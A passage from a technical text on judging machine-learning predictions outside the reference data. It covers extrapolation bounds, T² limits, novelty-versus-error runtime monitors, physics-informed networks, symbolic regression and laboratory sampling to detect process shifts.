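A check becomes more informative with an added assumption about the outcome. Suppose an engineer knows that the outcome can change by at most 3 for each unit of t, and that it is 17 at t = 3.5. Input B is 1.7 units further out, so its outcome must be between 11.9 and 22.1. That range includes both 16 and 20.4 and is more than twice as wide as the model's 95 percent interval. If A has a measured neighbour 0.1 units away, the same assumption puts A's outcome within 0.3 of the neighbour's. This bound comes from the engineer's knowledge of the process, and it fails for A if the process has changed since the neighbour was measured.

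So distance can justify caution without predicting an error. The reference data rule out much less at B than at A. It is accurate to record B as "outside the tested range", but T² can't show that the prediction there is wrong.

### Is every prediction an extrapolation?

One way to define an input as outside the training data is that it falls outside the data's convex hull. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 study by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, who argued that in high-dimensional spaces, such as those of images, new inputs almost never fall inside the hull. If so, even ordinary test images require extrapolation by this definition.

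In the DuPont reactor data, for example, the 55 batches don't vary at all in at least 946 of the 1,000 possible directions, so their convex hull has no thickness there. A new batch has its own sensor noise in those directions, so it will almost certainly lie outside the hull, even if it ran perfectly.

In high dimensions, the convex hull of the training data is a poor gate because nearly every new input falls outside it. Those inputs are not all equally risky. Held-out batches are outside the hull too, so their errors measure how well the model handles that kind of extrapolation. T² and SPE limits based on these batches allow for ordinary noise, so they distinguish a new batch with the usual scatter from one with a broken sensor, although both are outside the hull.

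The result counts against equating extrapolation with failure. Image classifiers can be accurate on test images outside the hull, just as the linear model can be right at B. A model can also be wrong on inputs close to the data.

### Should a monitor look for novelty or for errors?

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should reject wrong predictions, whether or not their inputs are unusual. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs for which it gives the correct answer. This set differs from the region covered by the training distribution because the model may be right about some unfamiliar inputs and wrong about some familiar ones.

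One example is a network that classifies small photographs. It was right for 93.7 percent of the original test images and for 80.4 percent after researchers brightened them by a factor of 2. Suppose a system receives 1,000 images of each kind, and a perfect novelty detector flags all the brightened ones. The system withholds 804 correct predictions to stop 196 wrong ones, and it still releases 63 wrong predictions on the original images, almost a quarter of all the errors.

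Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on 54 combinations of network and outside data set. They conclude that good novelty detection can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors by how well they detect novelty doesn't show which is best at catching errors. A 2026 review, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, likewise treats novelty as at best a rough proxy for error.

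The choice of target also affects the reference data. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that training sets often contain examples the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues found that removing these examples before fitting the monitor made it better at detecting errors.

They are right about how to judge a monitor when there are labelled examples of the inputs it will meet. If the brightened images have labels, there is no reason to count novel inputs instead of errors. But a developer can't label examples of a change nobody has anticipated, and a monitor that catches errors on brightened photographs may miss those caused by a new camera. Novelty detection is still useful here because it needs no examples of the change. It can show that the error rate measured in testing may no longer apply, though it can't estimate the new one.

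*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if the network's internal representation lacks the features that its final stage relies on. A camera image can look normal and produce a confident output even when those features are missing, so this check could catch errors that a check on the raw image would miss. But if someone remounts the camera at a slightly different angle, the runway and all its features may still be visible and the image may look like one from an ordinary approach, so both checks could miss an error in the estimated position.

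### When physical knowledge supports extrapolation

An engineer may have good reason to trust a prediction beyond the reference data. If the outcome follows a known law and its conditions still hold, the law provides information that the reference inputs don't contain.

Xu and colleagues show how developers can build such knowledge into a network. A standard network, which had to learn the whole relationship from examples, extrapolated in straight lines. With suitable nonlinear steps built into the network or its inputs, it could predict accurately outside its training conditions on tasks such as finding shortest paths and calculating the motion of several bodies under gravity. The knowledge has to match the task. Networks with units that square their inputs extrapolated a quadratic function well with two layers but failed with four, because the extra layers produced higher powers.

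A model can sometimes find the rule in the data. Cheng and colleagues used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula built from operations such as addition and division. From 102 training rows, it found formulas that correctly predicted every high-outcome test row in 72 of 100 tasks. Its predictions were correct 76.5 percent of the time when all the main inputs were within their training ranges and 69.8 percent when at least one was outside. Having an input outside its training range made fairly little difference for a method that often recovers the true rule.

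These tables are unusually favourable because a short, noise-free calculation produced most of the outcomes. On harder competition problems, the same method got only 15.7 percent of the high-outcome answers right. In a noisy process with 50 reference rows, a straight line and a line that levels off at t = 3 could fit about equally well, and a formula search might choose either.

Physical knowledge can also justify rejecting a prediction. If the process can't produce an outcome above 16, the linear model's prediction of 20.4 is impossible, whatever the T² limit. A prediction of 15 at the same input might still be acceptable. An engineer who overrides a flag should therefore record which law supports the prediction and where that law stops applying. The aldehydes in the opening section followed one trend up to about ten carbon atoms, and a chemist who knew the trend but not where it ended would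 have trusted the wrong predictions.

### Checking outcomes when they arrive

If nobody knows the law, a measurement at B can settle the question. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the two possible outcomes there, 16 and 20.4, are 4.4 standard deviations apart, so choosing the one closer to a single measurement would be right about 99 percent of the time. But the true response may be neither, so it's better to measure B several times and compare the average with the prediction.

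Outcome checks are even more important for A because no gate triggers them. Suppose a plant sends a random 5 percent of its released batches to the laboratory. If a new raw material shifts every outcome by 5, the first batch tested will probably reveal the shift. On average, that is the 20th batch after the change, but there is a 5 percent chance that the laboratory tests none of the first 58. If the result is reported late, the plant relies on wrong predictions for even more batches.

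Small shifts take longer to detect. The laboratory needs about 36 measurements for a shift of 0.5 to stand out by three standard errors, which means about 720 batches at a 5 percent sampling rate. Testing every batch for a while after a known change, such as a new supplier or a repaired sensor, would find the shift much sooner, but it wouldn't help with changes that nobody noticed.

The average error can also hide a change in the relationship. If the outcome becomes 10 + t instead of 10 + 2t, predictions are too high when t is positive and too low when it is negative. Over ordinary inputs, these errors average zero. Plotting the error against t or regressing the new outcomes on t would reveal the change.

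Outcome checks come too late if the first wrong prediction could cause serious harm. In that case, the engineer needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model, such as a pressure relief valve, or a small trial before full production. A successful trial at B supports predictions close to B, but it doesn't show what happens at t = 8.
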